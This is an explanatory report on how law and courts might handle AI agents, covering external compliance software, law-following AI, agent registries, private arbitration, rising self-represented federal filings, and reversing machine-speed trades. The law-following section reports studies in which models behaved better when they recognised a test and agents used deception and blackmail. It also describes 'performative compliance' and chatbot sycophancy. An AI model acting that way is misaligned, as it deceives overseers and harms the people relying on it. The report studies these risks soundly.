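Nobody has yet shown that the architecture reduces harm. Blycha and colleagues call their statements that it prevents certain failures "design claims". They have not yet published a formal specification, an analysis of how attackers might defeat it, or measurements of the delay the checks add. In November 2026 they were running simulations at a supercomputing centre to compare it with existing controls, but had no results to report.

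They do cite two studies of a related idea, in which researchers at Flinders University in Australia put a layer of fixed rules between AI models and people seeking government advice. In one study, which scored about 12,600 responses, the rules improved all four models. In the other, the refusal rates of ten models differed by up to 95.9 percentage points without the rules and by up to 21.9 with them. This suggests that rules outside a model can make different models behave more alike. But these systems only answered questions, and the larger study advises against applying its recommendations to AI agents.

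Most of the paper's authors work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the architecture. Three of them also work for LexChip, which has applied for a patent on a hardware version. They disclose this, and they intend the protocols that connect different companies' systems to be open to anyone. Still, they could profit if governments accept their claim that economies will need something like this architecture.

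The paper also concedes that the system is only as good as its terms, and that badly drafted terms could do more harm than good. For example, a price limit and a list of approved customers would not stop an agent from misleading those customers.

A more basic limit is that the system relies heavily on contracts, but many accident victims have no contract with anyone involved. The clinic that lost its vaccines had no agreement with the booking company or the courier. Blycha and colleagues call the position of such people the most significant legal question their design leaves open.

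Checking acts one at a time can also miss harm that many lawful acts cause together. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt wrote with Nicholas Caputo and others, warns that large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules meant to stop people from manipulating financial markets. The architecture can check for patterns across many transactions, but only if the parties give it access to enough of them. If they encrypt everything to protect business secrets, it will miss patterns that appear only in the content.

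### Training agents to refuse unlawful acts

Developers could instead build the rules into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to serve their principals only within the law. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal and seems worth the risk.

A law-following agent could prevent harms that a list of limits would miss. In the ladder example, a spending cap wouldn't have stopped the shop's agent from inventing a safety certificate. A law-following agent should recognise that a false certificate could be fraud and refuse to write one, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. It should also avoid harming strangers, with whom it has no contract.

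Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because AI models can read statutes and reason about them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model had earned several A+ grades by spring 2025.

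O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law of injuries, and are unsure which other laws to include. They are open to letting an agent take some legal risk. An agent that refused to do anything possibly unlawful would be of little use to a business, since lawyers often disagree about what the law allows.

O'Keefe and colleagues have their strongest case when governments use the agents. Legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does less to restrain them. A human official may also refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison. If governments replace officials with agents that obey any order, they remove that safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone uses it in government.

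The main objection is that nobody knows how to provide that proof. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites experiments in which models behaved better when they recognised a test, and others in which agents used deception and blackmail, often despite explicit instructions not to. An agent might therefore learn to look lawful during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards, which she calls "performative compliance". O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods don't reliably produce law-following agents.

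Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the wording of the law or its purpose. An agent that follows the wording may find a harmful act that the wording allows. An agent that follows the purpose has to make the kind of moral and social judgments that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by using law instead of values. They would reply that law at least has legislatures and courts to settle disagreements about what it requires, while no institution has that authority over morality.

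Refusals can also cause harm. Workshop participants imagined an agent that had learned that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refused a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. In trying to prevent crime, the agent might break discrimination law.

External checks and law-abiding agents would probably work better together than separately. Blycha and colleagues see them as complementary, because an agent that avoids unlawful acts leaves less for the software to block. The software can run where the agent can't alter it, and it records the reason for each decision. Hernandez Delgado likewise recommends limiting what an agent can do and continuing to monitor it once it is in use.

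### Registration and agents outside the system

A company can check an agent's authority only if it knows which agent it is dealing with. Several companies already sell products that identify agents. Palo Alto Networks launched one in May 2026 that lists a company's agents, gives each one credentials for a single task and cancels those credentials when the task ends. Microsoft and Entrust offer related services. Like the technical protocols discussed earlier, these products don't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority.

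Governments could tie agents more firmly to legal persons. Blycha and colleagues propose extending national digital identity schemes to AI agents, which no such scheme yet verifies. They also report that Singapore is considering whether to adapt the web address system to track agents and whether it needs a national registry.

Registration could come with conditions. Hernandez Delgado compares agents to Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts, which are not legal persons but have their own assets and need a regulator's approval to operate. A regulator could similarly require an agent to pass tests and have money set aside for claims before it starts work, and withdraw approval if the agent repeatedly tried to break the law. But the cost of meeting these conditions could favour large companies over small ones.

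The obvious weakness of this view is unregistered agents. A person who wants to commit fraud can run a freely available model on a private computer, where no registry or checking software can reach it. Blycha and colleagues reply that registered companies can refuse to deal with such an agent, as a bank turns away a customer who won't show identification. Any company can adopt this rule without waiting for a new law.

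Refusing to deal with unregistered agents works well for trade, because an agent can't buy coffee from a roaster that won't sell to it. It works less well against an agent that breaks into a computer system, because breaking in doesn't require the owner's agreement.

The benefits also depend on how many companies join. If 30 percent of companies take part and they trade with each other at random, both sides will be in the system in only 9 percent of dealings:

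0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

With 90 percent taking part, the figure is 81 percent. A company that joins early can still check that its own agent stays within its mandate, and that check would have stopped the 400 kg order. But checks that depend on both sides' records will be of little use until most trading partners have joined, so early members pay for something that mainly helps later ones.

### Private decisions for the disputes that remain

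Some agents will pass every check and still leave a customer with the wrong goods. Many supporters of faster enforcement want private systems to decide the resulting disputes, and large online marketplaces have run such systems for years. Typically, a buyer chooses the problem from a list, software looks at evidence such as the parcel's tracking record and suggests a refund or return, and staff step in if the two sides can't agree.

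Colin Rule, who used to run online dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal, has said the system handled about 60 million disputes a year and that software resolved around 90 percent of them without staff. No court handles close to that many. The figures measure the system's speed and reach, but not how often its decisions were right.

Much of this success comes from the marketplace's power over the parties. It can often return the buyer's money itself, and a seller who ignores its decision may lose the right to sell there. The European Union's platform for online disputes had no such power, so businesses could ignore it. They agreed to take part in only about 2 percent of the complaints it received, which left around 200 cases a year, and the platform closed in July 2025.

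Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, is another option. By April 2026 the American Arbitration Association had published two papers on commerce between AI agents. One proposes a "Legal Context Protocol". In the other, the Association's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that the market won't produce the missing legal rules by itself. They argue that if companies wait, courts will apply doctrines made for people, with expensive and inconsistent results. They want the companies building this trade to design the rules now, together with the institutions that support it.

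The Association is one of those institutions and earns fees from arbitration, so it would benefit if companies took this advice. In November 2025 it also introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews each draft decision. If a review takes half an hour, one person can complete 16 in an eight-hour day. That would greatly improve on most courts but would still be far too few for a million complaints about spice.

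Vaughn (2026), in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, describes a rival from the cryptocurrency industry called the Internet Court, which uses 1,001 AI validators to decide a case for less than $1.50. At that price, deciding a million disputes over $6 jars would cost up to $1.5 million, a quarter of the money at stake. The article, which appears to be machine-written, gives no caseload or error rate for either service.

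The large number of validators may improve accuracy less than it seems to. A majority of 1,001 validators would almost always be right if each were right 60 percent of the time and they made their mistakes independently. But validators running on similar models would tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes would add very little to the first.

Neither kind of arbitrator removes the need for courts. When the loser of an arbitration refuses to pay, the winner normally has to ask a court to enforce the decision. A private system can avoid this only if it already holds the money or can take away something the loser needs.

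### Who writes the rules, and what happens to precedent

Two large companies can negotiate the code in their contract along with the words. A shopper's agent will more often have to accept a shop's standard terms or go elsewhere. Businesses haven't always applied their standard terms. A hotel with an $80 late-cancellation fee might waive it for a guest whose mother has just died. Software that collects the fee automatically will make this exception only if somebody thought to include it.

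Public law has the same problem. The Institute for Law & AI notes that automatic compliance could give force to rarely enforced rules that legislators never meant anyone to apply so aggressively. Designers also have to decide how an agent should read an unclear statute, and whom to favour when the law must balance consumers against companies. When a judge makes such a choice, the losing side gets reasons and can usually appeal, but a programmer's choice could affect millions of transactions before anyone knows about it. Governments that automated enforcement have already run into this danger.

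Blycha and colleagues agree that AI developers shouldn't own or run the systems that govern their agents, since nobody should judge their own case. They want the registry to be independent and the system's operators to owe duties to a court or regulator. These safeguards would help keep the records accurate, but they don't give a shopper any more power over the terms.

Courts might also receive too few cases to keep the law up to date. If software blocks the obvious breaches and private systems settle the rest, judges may go for years without deciding how much notice is reasonable when an agent ends a supply contract. The 14 days in a popular template could become the usual notice period without anyone having to defend it. Kolt warns that as AI agents write and interpret more of the law, legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle.

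Blycha and colleagues expect courts to keep deciding what the law means. Their software would apply each ruling according to its current legal status, so agents could adjust almost immediately if a higher court overruled it. Better records might also make the cases that still reach court easier to decide. But the software can pass on a new ruling only after someone has brought a case and a court has decided it.

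Disputes over web addresses are a more encouraging example. Since 1999 trademark owners have been able to take these disputes to private panels, which decide them on written submissions. The panels have handled tens of thousands of cases. They publish their decisions and often follow earlier ones, so precedent has developed outside the courts. The companies that register web addresses carry out the rulings unless the loser goes to court within ten business days.

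A private system for AI agents could copy all of this without publishing every decision. If it handled 60 million disputes a year and published full reasons for one in 100,000, it would still produce 600 rulings. But companies often choose private dispute resolution because it is confidential, and a service that depends on their fees has little reason to publish decisions that might embarrass them. Legislators would probably have to require publication.

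## Are courts already receiving more than they can hear?

A chatbot should make the most difference to self-represented litigants, people who bring or defend a case without a lawyer, because it can write documents they would otherwise struggle to produce. US federal courts are a good place to look for this effect because they record whether each party to a civil case has a lawyer.

Shah and Levy examined about 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out those brought by prisoners. The self-represented share stayed close to 11 percent for almost two decades and then rose quickly:

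| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. The number of cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer roughly doubled, while the number in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so most of the new litigants probably would not have hired a lawyer anyway. But the totals would not show whether some people dropped their lawyers while others hired them.

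The increase is large for self-represented cases but modest for the courts as a whole. It adds about 18,000 cases a year, or roughly four a week for each of the 94 federal district courts. Total civil filings in 2025 were about 14 percent above their earlier average.

### More filings in each case, but no longer wait

Each case also produces more paper. A court keeps a docket, a running list of everything the parties file and the judge orders. In the 54 districts with complete records, a self-represented case used to produce 16.9 docket entries in its first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025 it produced 23.3, an increase of 38 percent. The number of these cases per court had also grown by about 87 percent, so the total number of entries was 158 percent higher:

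1.38 × 1.87 = 2.58

Entries in cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Lawyers also use AI, and they have more to answer when the other side files more.

Shah and Levy found that cases still took about as long as before. Among cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, the share that finished within 180 days was about the same as in 2015 to 2019. They did not use a simple average because the recent cases that have already ended are mostly the quick ones, which would make the courts look faster than they are. Cases with lawyers did not slow down either.

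Even a 10% rise in filings should sharply slow a court that is close to its limit, so these courts probably had spare capacity or found ways to create it. Judges may have worked longer hours, left more to their staff or read each filing less carefully. Docket records show filing dates but not how long anyone spent reading each document, so they can rule out a large increase in delay but not an increase in error.

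Case outcomes changed little after chatbots arrived. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent. Clear wins for the self-represented side stayed below 1 percent.

If most of the new cases were hopeless, dismissals should have risen more than they did. The number of settlements also rose, from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these may have been for very little money, but hundreds more people each quarter are probably getting something from a court case.

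### Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused any of this. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no similar group without access to compare them with.

The pattern does fit an AI explanation well. In all but six states, there were more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, which makes a local explanation unlikely. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task at the start is to write a clear account of what happened. It was almost absent from patent and securities cases, which need experts and years of work.

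*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, reaches a similar result from about 2.8 million filings. The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff averaged 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94 percent afterwards, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Its annual increase went from less than 0.1 percentage points to about 3, with no sudden jump at the release, as one would expect if people gradually learned what chatbots could do. Because the two studies use much of the same court data, their agreement is mainly evidence that the calculations are correct.

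Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, came closer to testing the cause by comparing ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. Most prisoners can't easily use a chatbot, but a new court rule or a change in how clerks record cases would probably affect both groups. By 2025 the self-represented share of ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to that of prisoners' petitions. The figure falls to 5.7 points after adjusting for a difference between the two groups' trends that existed before ChatGPT.

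Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because more than 90 percent of them already represented themselves, so that share had little room to rise. It fell slightly, which accounts for part of the gap. Employees of micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, wrote the paper. They disclose this, and the court figures come from public records.

Two of their other findings help to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Filings did not increase in California's small claims courts, where lawyers can't appear and a claim fits on a one-page form, so people had little need for a chatbot's help with writing. Immigration cases without a lawyer rose steeply between 2022 and 2025, but mostly because the government was detaining more people, who then asked courts to release them. A researcher who looked only at the immigration total could easily have attributed the effects of a policy change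 to chatbots.

Taken together, this evidence makes it likely that AI caused a good part of the increase. No study has shown how large a part.

### Looking for AI in the text

Shah and Levy took 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026.

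Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that AI-text detectors provide only limited evidence of whether AI wrote a text. They wrongly flag the work of non-native English speakers more often than that of native speakers, and they miss a lot of AI text after it is paraphrased. In one experiment, paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent.

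Only one of 800 older complaints was wrongly flagged as AI text, which eases the worry about false alarms but does not remove it. The complaints came from an archive built mostly from contributions by lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it contains relatively few by self-represented people, who may be more likely to write English as a second language. The true figure would be higher than 18 percent if some AI text went undetected, or if self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do.

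State courts hear more than 90 percent of American civil cases. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a November 2026 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the first attempt to measure AI use in these courts, a study of complaints in four of them. Such estimates can be unreliable. One detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing repeats standard phrases and uses a narrow vocabulary, which makes AI text harder to detect.

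To choose sensible settings, the Stanford team needed documents that AI had certainly helped to write. They found them in a database where the legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects cases in which judges caught people citing decisions that don't exist. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, the database listed 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries by November. The team then estimated how many new complaints resembled these filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT.

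By this method, the share of examined Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the figure also holds for San Francisco and excludes debt collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara the share rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026 among self-represented people, and was about a third among lawyers.

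The method has its own weakness, because people who file invented citations are probably careless users of AI. A lawyer who edits a draft thoroughly may produce a filing that looks nothing like theirs. The researchers call their estimates conservative, so the true share could well be higher.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show how many extra cases AI has brought to court. If a lawyer uses AI to draft a complaint she would have filed anyway, the court receives no extra cases. A person who asks a chatbot whether he has a claim, and then writes the complaint himself, may add a case that the detector would miss.

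### Complaints that look better and do worse

*The New Pro Se* also compares the results of complaints that look AI-written with those of other complaints. It covers 12,842 complaints filed by people representing themselves in civil rights cases and a mixed group of other federal statutory cases. Cohen-Sasson used three simple measures instead of a commercial detector: how much sentence length varies, how often words typical of AI appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the flagged group includes some that people wrote without AI. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

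The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the others. They did worse in court:

| Self-represented complaints filed after ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment for one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

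The difference in wins means little, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment and the plaintiff won about three of them. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but it covers only cases that have ended, and many recent ones have not.

Several things could explain this. Federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can add citations more easily than it can add facts it doesn't know. In the past, people with weak claims may also have given up when they tried to write the complaint. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so someone with a poor case may think it is a good one after using one.

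This seems to conflict with the finding that results have hardly changed overall, but the two are compatible. Flagged complaints made up about 18 percent of the ended cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. If AI raised their dismissal rate by 7.5 points, the rate for all the cases together would rise by only about 1.3 points:

0.175 × 7.5 = 1.3

Shah and Levy found a rise of about 3 points, using a different definition of dismissal. The effect on the average case could therefore be small now but grow as more people use AI.

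In the same data, 79 percent of plaintiffs in the flagged group had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent in the other group, so a few obsessive litigants are unlikely to explain the increase. But the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford to pay, fell from 42 to 36 percent. The new litigants seem somewhat better off on average than the old ones, so AI may have helped more people use the federal courts but helped the poorest people less.

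### The 84 possible cases of agentic flooding

Schmitz and colleagues looked beyond courts and beyond the United States. They searched 12 countries for surges in demand across 13 areas of government, including benefits, taxes and justice. Language models searched the web and suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. A service entered the dataset only if it met three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make it easier to send requests to the service
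- there was evidence that demand had changed in a way that fitted this
- officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI

Fewer than one in twenty candidates qualified, which left 84. In 58 of them, officials themselves had blamed AI.

The last condition makes the list more credible, but it also means the list can't show whether the people who blamed AI were right. Only 25 of the cases have figures for demand over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT was released. The list probably also leaves out surges that nobody has publicly explained.

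When governments responded, they introduced AI tools in 21 cases, for example to sort public comments or spot fake medical certificates. They added friction in 14 cases and made minor changes to the service's design in 13.

Schmitz and colleagues see no severe operational risk, both because friction has worked in the past and because the strain so far has been modest compared with earlier surges, such as organised campaigns that sent agencies huge numbers of comments. However, they did not measure how well the recent responses worked.

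The conclusion is also weaker for courts than for governments in general. The more serious cases on the list include lawsuits in German social courts, money claims in England and Wales, electronic payment orders in South Korea and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands. A successful claim in any of these is worth money or obliges officials to act, and difficult paperwork used to keep the number of claims down. A ministry can answer 10,000 copies of the same comment all at once, but a court that receives 10,000 lawsuits usually has to open a file for each.

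### Other explanations in Germany, Britain and American state courts

Caseloads at some German social courts rose by 55 percent in 2025, and the courts attribute most of the increase to AI. Schmitz and colleagues explain that people now challenge costly refusals of benefits more often because doing so has become easy, though there is no evidence that they win more often.

Checking this explanation requires knowing the number of refusals. Suppose 5 percent of 100,000 refusals used to lead to a lawsuit, or 5,000 in total. A 55 percent increase would bring that total to 7,750. The share of refusals leading to a lawsuit could have risen to 7.75 percent, which would fit the AI explanation. But the same increase would occur if the share stayed at 5 percent and the number of refusals rose to 155,000.

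In England and Wales, people can ask the Administrative Court to review whether a public body acted lawfully. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 2,630 such applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025. If the second half matched the first, the year's total would be 5,260, or 44 percent more than in 2025. Most of the applications concern matters such as housing, planning and social security.

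Mr Justice Chamberlain, who is in charge of the court, told a meeting in June that he suspected people without lawyers were using AI to file claims. He is well placed to notice a change in the claims, but this is only a suspicion. The court also received many claims before AI chatbots were available. The recent rise looks much less unusual next to the mid-2010s, when immigration cases were attracting most of the attention, and the court regularly received more than 2,000 civil applications a year in the 1990s and 2000s.

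One possible check is whether judges now refuse more applications at the permission stage, where they filter out claims with no real prospect of success. Guy and Tomlinson note that a higher refusal rate may point to more weak claims, some of them written with AI. But it could also mean that busy judges have become stricter. A steady rate would be consistent with AI helping people with good and bad claims equally.

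Caseloads can change substantially for reasons unrelated to AI. British employment tribunals still charged fees in 2016, so anyone comparing that year's caseload with today's would find a large increase and might wrongly attribute it to chatbots instead of the end of fees. A change in employment law or a wave of redundancies can have a similar effect.

Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings in American state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts said that administrators don't know whether AI was responsible, but that nothing in the economy seemed to explain why contract cases rose while injury and property cases did not.

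AI probably does not explain most of that increase, which began too early. The self-represented share of federal cases had not yet changed in fiscal 2023, and only 1 percent of the federal complaints sampled from that year showed signs of AI. Contract cases also include debt collection, in which companies have long filed standard claims in bulk. A recovery in debt collection after the pandemic could have produced the same increase.

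### People with chatbots and agents acting alone

Almost all of this evidence concerns people using chatbots to write documents. AI agents could increase the courts' workload in two other ways, and either could increase it far more.

A tenant whose landlord has kept her $900 deposit can ask a chatbot to write a claim, but she still has to decide to sue, check the document, pay the fee and send it. She will probably do this once. An agent that watches her bank account might notice that the deposit is late, file the claim and answer the landlord's defence while she is asleep. It could do the same for every late refund and overcharge, and so could the agents of a million other people.

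Agents could also create the disputes. If the woman whose agent booked the wrong Friday wrote to the small claims court by hand, no AI detector would flag her letter, even though her case would exist only because an agent made a mistake.

In almost all of the 84 surges, people still filed the requests themselves. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that officials notice long, oddly polished letters much more easily than a short form that software has filled in. Agents may therefore already be filing some claims unnoticed.

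The federal studies are even less able to detect disputes over agents' transactions. An ordinary contract dispute can normally reach a federal court only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, so a dispute over a plane ticket would not normally qualify. Small claims courts are a more likely place for such cases, and the lack of any increase in California suggests that few have arrived. But many buyers will have gone to their bank or the shop first, so their disputes would not appear in any court's figures.

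The studies also leave out the kind of event that a faulty agent might cause. In fiscal 2020, one federal district in Florida received about 196,000 self-represented filings, more than 1,400 times its usual number, because of a mass lawsuit over earplugs made by 3M. Shah and Levy removed that district's figures, as did Zhang and colleagues. This makes sense in a study of how individuals decide to sue, since the earplug cases would have hidden everything else. But if a popular shopping agent overcharged millions of people in one week, the resulting cases might look much like the earplug cases, and a study designed the same way would remove them too.

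### What would show that agents' cases had arrived

Courts could look for agents that file by themselves in records they already keep:

| Record | What might point to agents |
|---|---|
| Claims per person | Many ordinary people with five or ten claims each, instead of one |
| Time taken to reply | Answers within minutes of the other side's filing, at any hour |
| Claims on short forms | A jump in small claims, where writing was never the main obstacle |
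| Hearings | Claimants who don't know what their own case is about |

None of these signs would be proof, because a law firm can file hundreds of claims in a night with ordinary software, and some people have always forgotten what they signed. Several signs together would be more convincing, especially if they began soon after a popular agent became able to file claims. Shah and Levy already plan to measure whether the time between filings has shortened.

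To count disputes over AI agents' transactions, courts would need to collect new information, because federal case categories describe the legal subject and not who or what made the purchase. The simplest way would be to ask on the claim form whether an AI agent made or changed the transaction. Some people would not know the answer, but a rough count would be better than none.

Banks and marketplaces would probably see these disputes before courts do. If they recorded which purchases agents made, they could compare the dispute rate for agents' purchases with the rate for people's. The total number of disputes alone could mislead, because it would also rise if agents bought more.

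Counting people as well as cases would also help. A class action on behalf of a million customers is recorded as one case, so a court's case count could stay flat while the number of people with a complaint rose sharply.

Finally, courts would have to combine their records. Suppose one in 10,000 of the two million households with an unwanted jar of spice went to a small claims court. The same grocer would face 200 claims in a few weeks, which should be easy to spot. But if the households were spread evenly across 100 courts, each court would receive only two claims, and no clerk would have reason to suspect anything unusual.

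## Can a completed machine transaction be undone?

A slow court can still correct a transaction if the money is recoverable when the court rules. Suppose a wholesaler's agent pays an $80,000 invoice twice, and the supplier keeps the second payment. If the supplier is still trading in three years, the court can order it to repay the money with interest, but if the supplier has spent the money and closed, the wholesaler wins a judgment it can't collect.

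AI agents make the second outcome more likely because they can pass money on as fast as they receive it. But courts aren't the only ones who can undo a transaction. Stock exchanges, banks and the people who run a blockchain have all done it, sometimes on the same day.

### Rescission, restitution and freezing orders

Rescission cancels a contract, and each side gives back what it received. It needs a legal ground, such as a mistake or a lie that persuaded one side to agree. *Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021) explains that courts are strict about mistakes partly because people who regret a bargain might invent a mistake afterwards. Rescission also requires that both sides can still be put roughly back where they started. If the buyer of the $20 camera resells it that evening to someone who doesn't know about the error, the shop will probably not get the camera back.

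Restitution requires people to return a benefit they have no right to keep, even if they did nothing wrong. The wholesaler could use it to recover the second payment, but would have to know who received the money. An honest recipient may also have a defence if it has since spent the money on something it would not otherwise have bought.

Both remedies can come too late, so a claimant may first ask for a freezing order, which forbids the other side to move its assets before judgment. In England, the claimant needs a good arguable case and evidence of a real risk that the assets will disappear, and must usually promise to pay for any harm the order causes if it proves unjustified. Since *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), American federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets just to protect an ordinary claim for damages, though state law sometimes offers a substitute.

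Courts can act quickly when they need to. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid hackers about $950,000 in bitcoin to unlock a customer's computers. Investigators traced most of the coins to an account at Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and an English judge froze them without knowing who the hackers were. The order was useful because an identifiable company controlled the account and could comply.

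Asking a court to freeze the money suits a few large losses. If each application took a judge half an hour, 1,000 of them would take 500 hours. Judges often grant freezing orders before the other side can respond, so granting them in bulk would freeze the money of some people who had done nothing wrong.

### The trades of 6 May 2010

Stock markets had to deal with transactions at machine speed long before AI agents appeared. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling on news of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5 percent further within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that shares in Procter & Gamble fell by about 36 percent and that one stock that had opened above $40 traded at a penny (Schapiro, 2010).

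The penny prices came from "stub quotes", absurd prices that some trading firms posted to meet their duty to offer to buy and sell at all times. The firms never expected anyone to accept these prices, but other traders' programs did when the serious offers ran out.

An automatic control reacted first, pausing trading in the main share-index future for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The price then rebounded. Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out what is happening, but it can be long enough for new orders to arrive.

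After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade at a price 60 percent or more away from the stock's price at 2:40 p.m. According to MarketWatch's summary of the final official report, there were over 20,000 such trades in more than 300 securities. The exchanges didn't need a court because they knew which firms were on each side, and those firms had agreed in advance to rules that allowed cancellation. Shares and money also changed hands three business days after a trade at the time, so cancelling a trade mostly meant correcting a record before anyone had paid. American markets have since cut that gap to one day.

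The 60 percent cut-off produced some arbitrary results. Suppose a stock traded at $40 at 2:40 p.m. An owner who then sold at $15.60, 61 percent lower, would have got the shares back, but one who sold at $16.40, 59 percent lower, would not. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many trades at badly depressed prices were never cancelled.

Traders also could not predict the 60 percent threshold. The exchanges' rules set a minimum of 10 percent for an event affecting five or more securities but let the exchanges choose a higher figure. Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010), a notice about changing those rules, acknowledges that the choice of 60 percent was neither clear nor transparent to the market and added to the confusion.

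Cancellation can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares at a penny each and resold them minutes later at $38. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader gets $10 back but still owes 1,000 shares to the second buyer. If the price has risen to $40, the trader must spend $40,000 to deliver shares they sold for $38,000. Traders who fear this may refuse to buy in a crash, when the market most needs buyers.

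### Trading halts and fixed thresholds

Regulators responded with rules that made bad trades less likely and cancellations more predictable. Within weeks the SEC approved a trial in which trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The SEC said a pause gives new buyers and sellers time to enter the market and arrive at a reasonable price.

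A later system, called limit up-limit down, blocks trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This is a form of runtime enforcement, and it leaves fewer trades to cancel.

For the remaining errors, the exchanges adopted fixed thresholds. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* gives a threshold of 10 percent away from a reference price for stocks priced at $25 or less. For events affecting 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30 percent. Traders could now work out in advance which trades the exchanges might cancel.

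### Knight Capital's four million trades

The new rules faced a hard test on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital was a broker handling about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code split large orders into many small ones, and Knight had since moved the function that signalled to it when an order was complete.

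When the market opened, new orders triggered the old code, which kept sending small orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this started the old code on those as well.

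Knight lost more than $460 million. *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, cites a newspaper report that Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades and that the SEC refused. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 percent, and the other trades stood.

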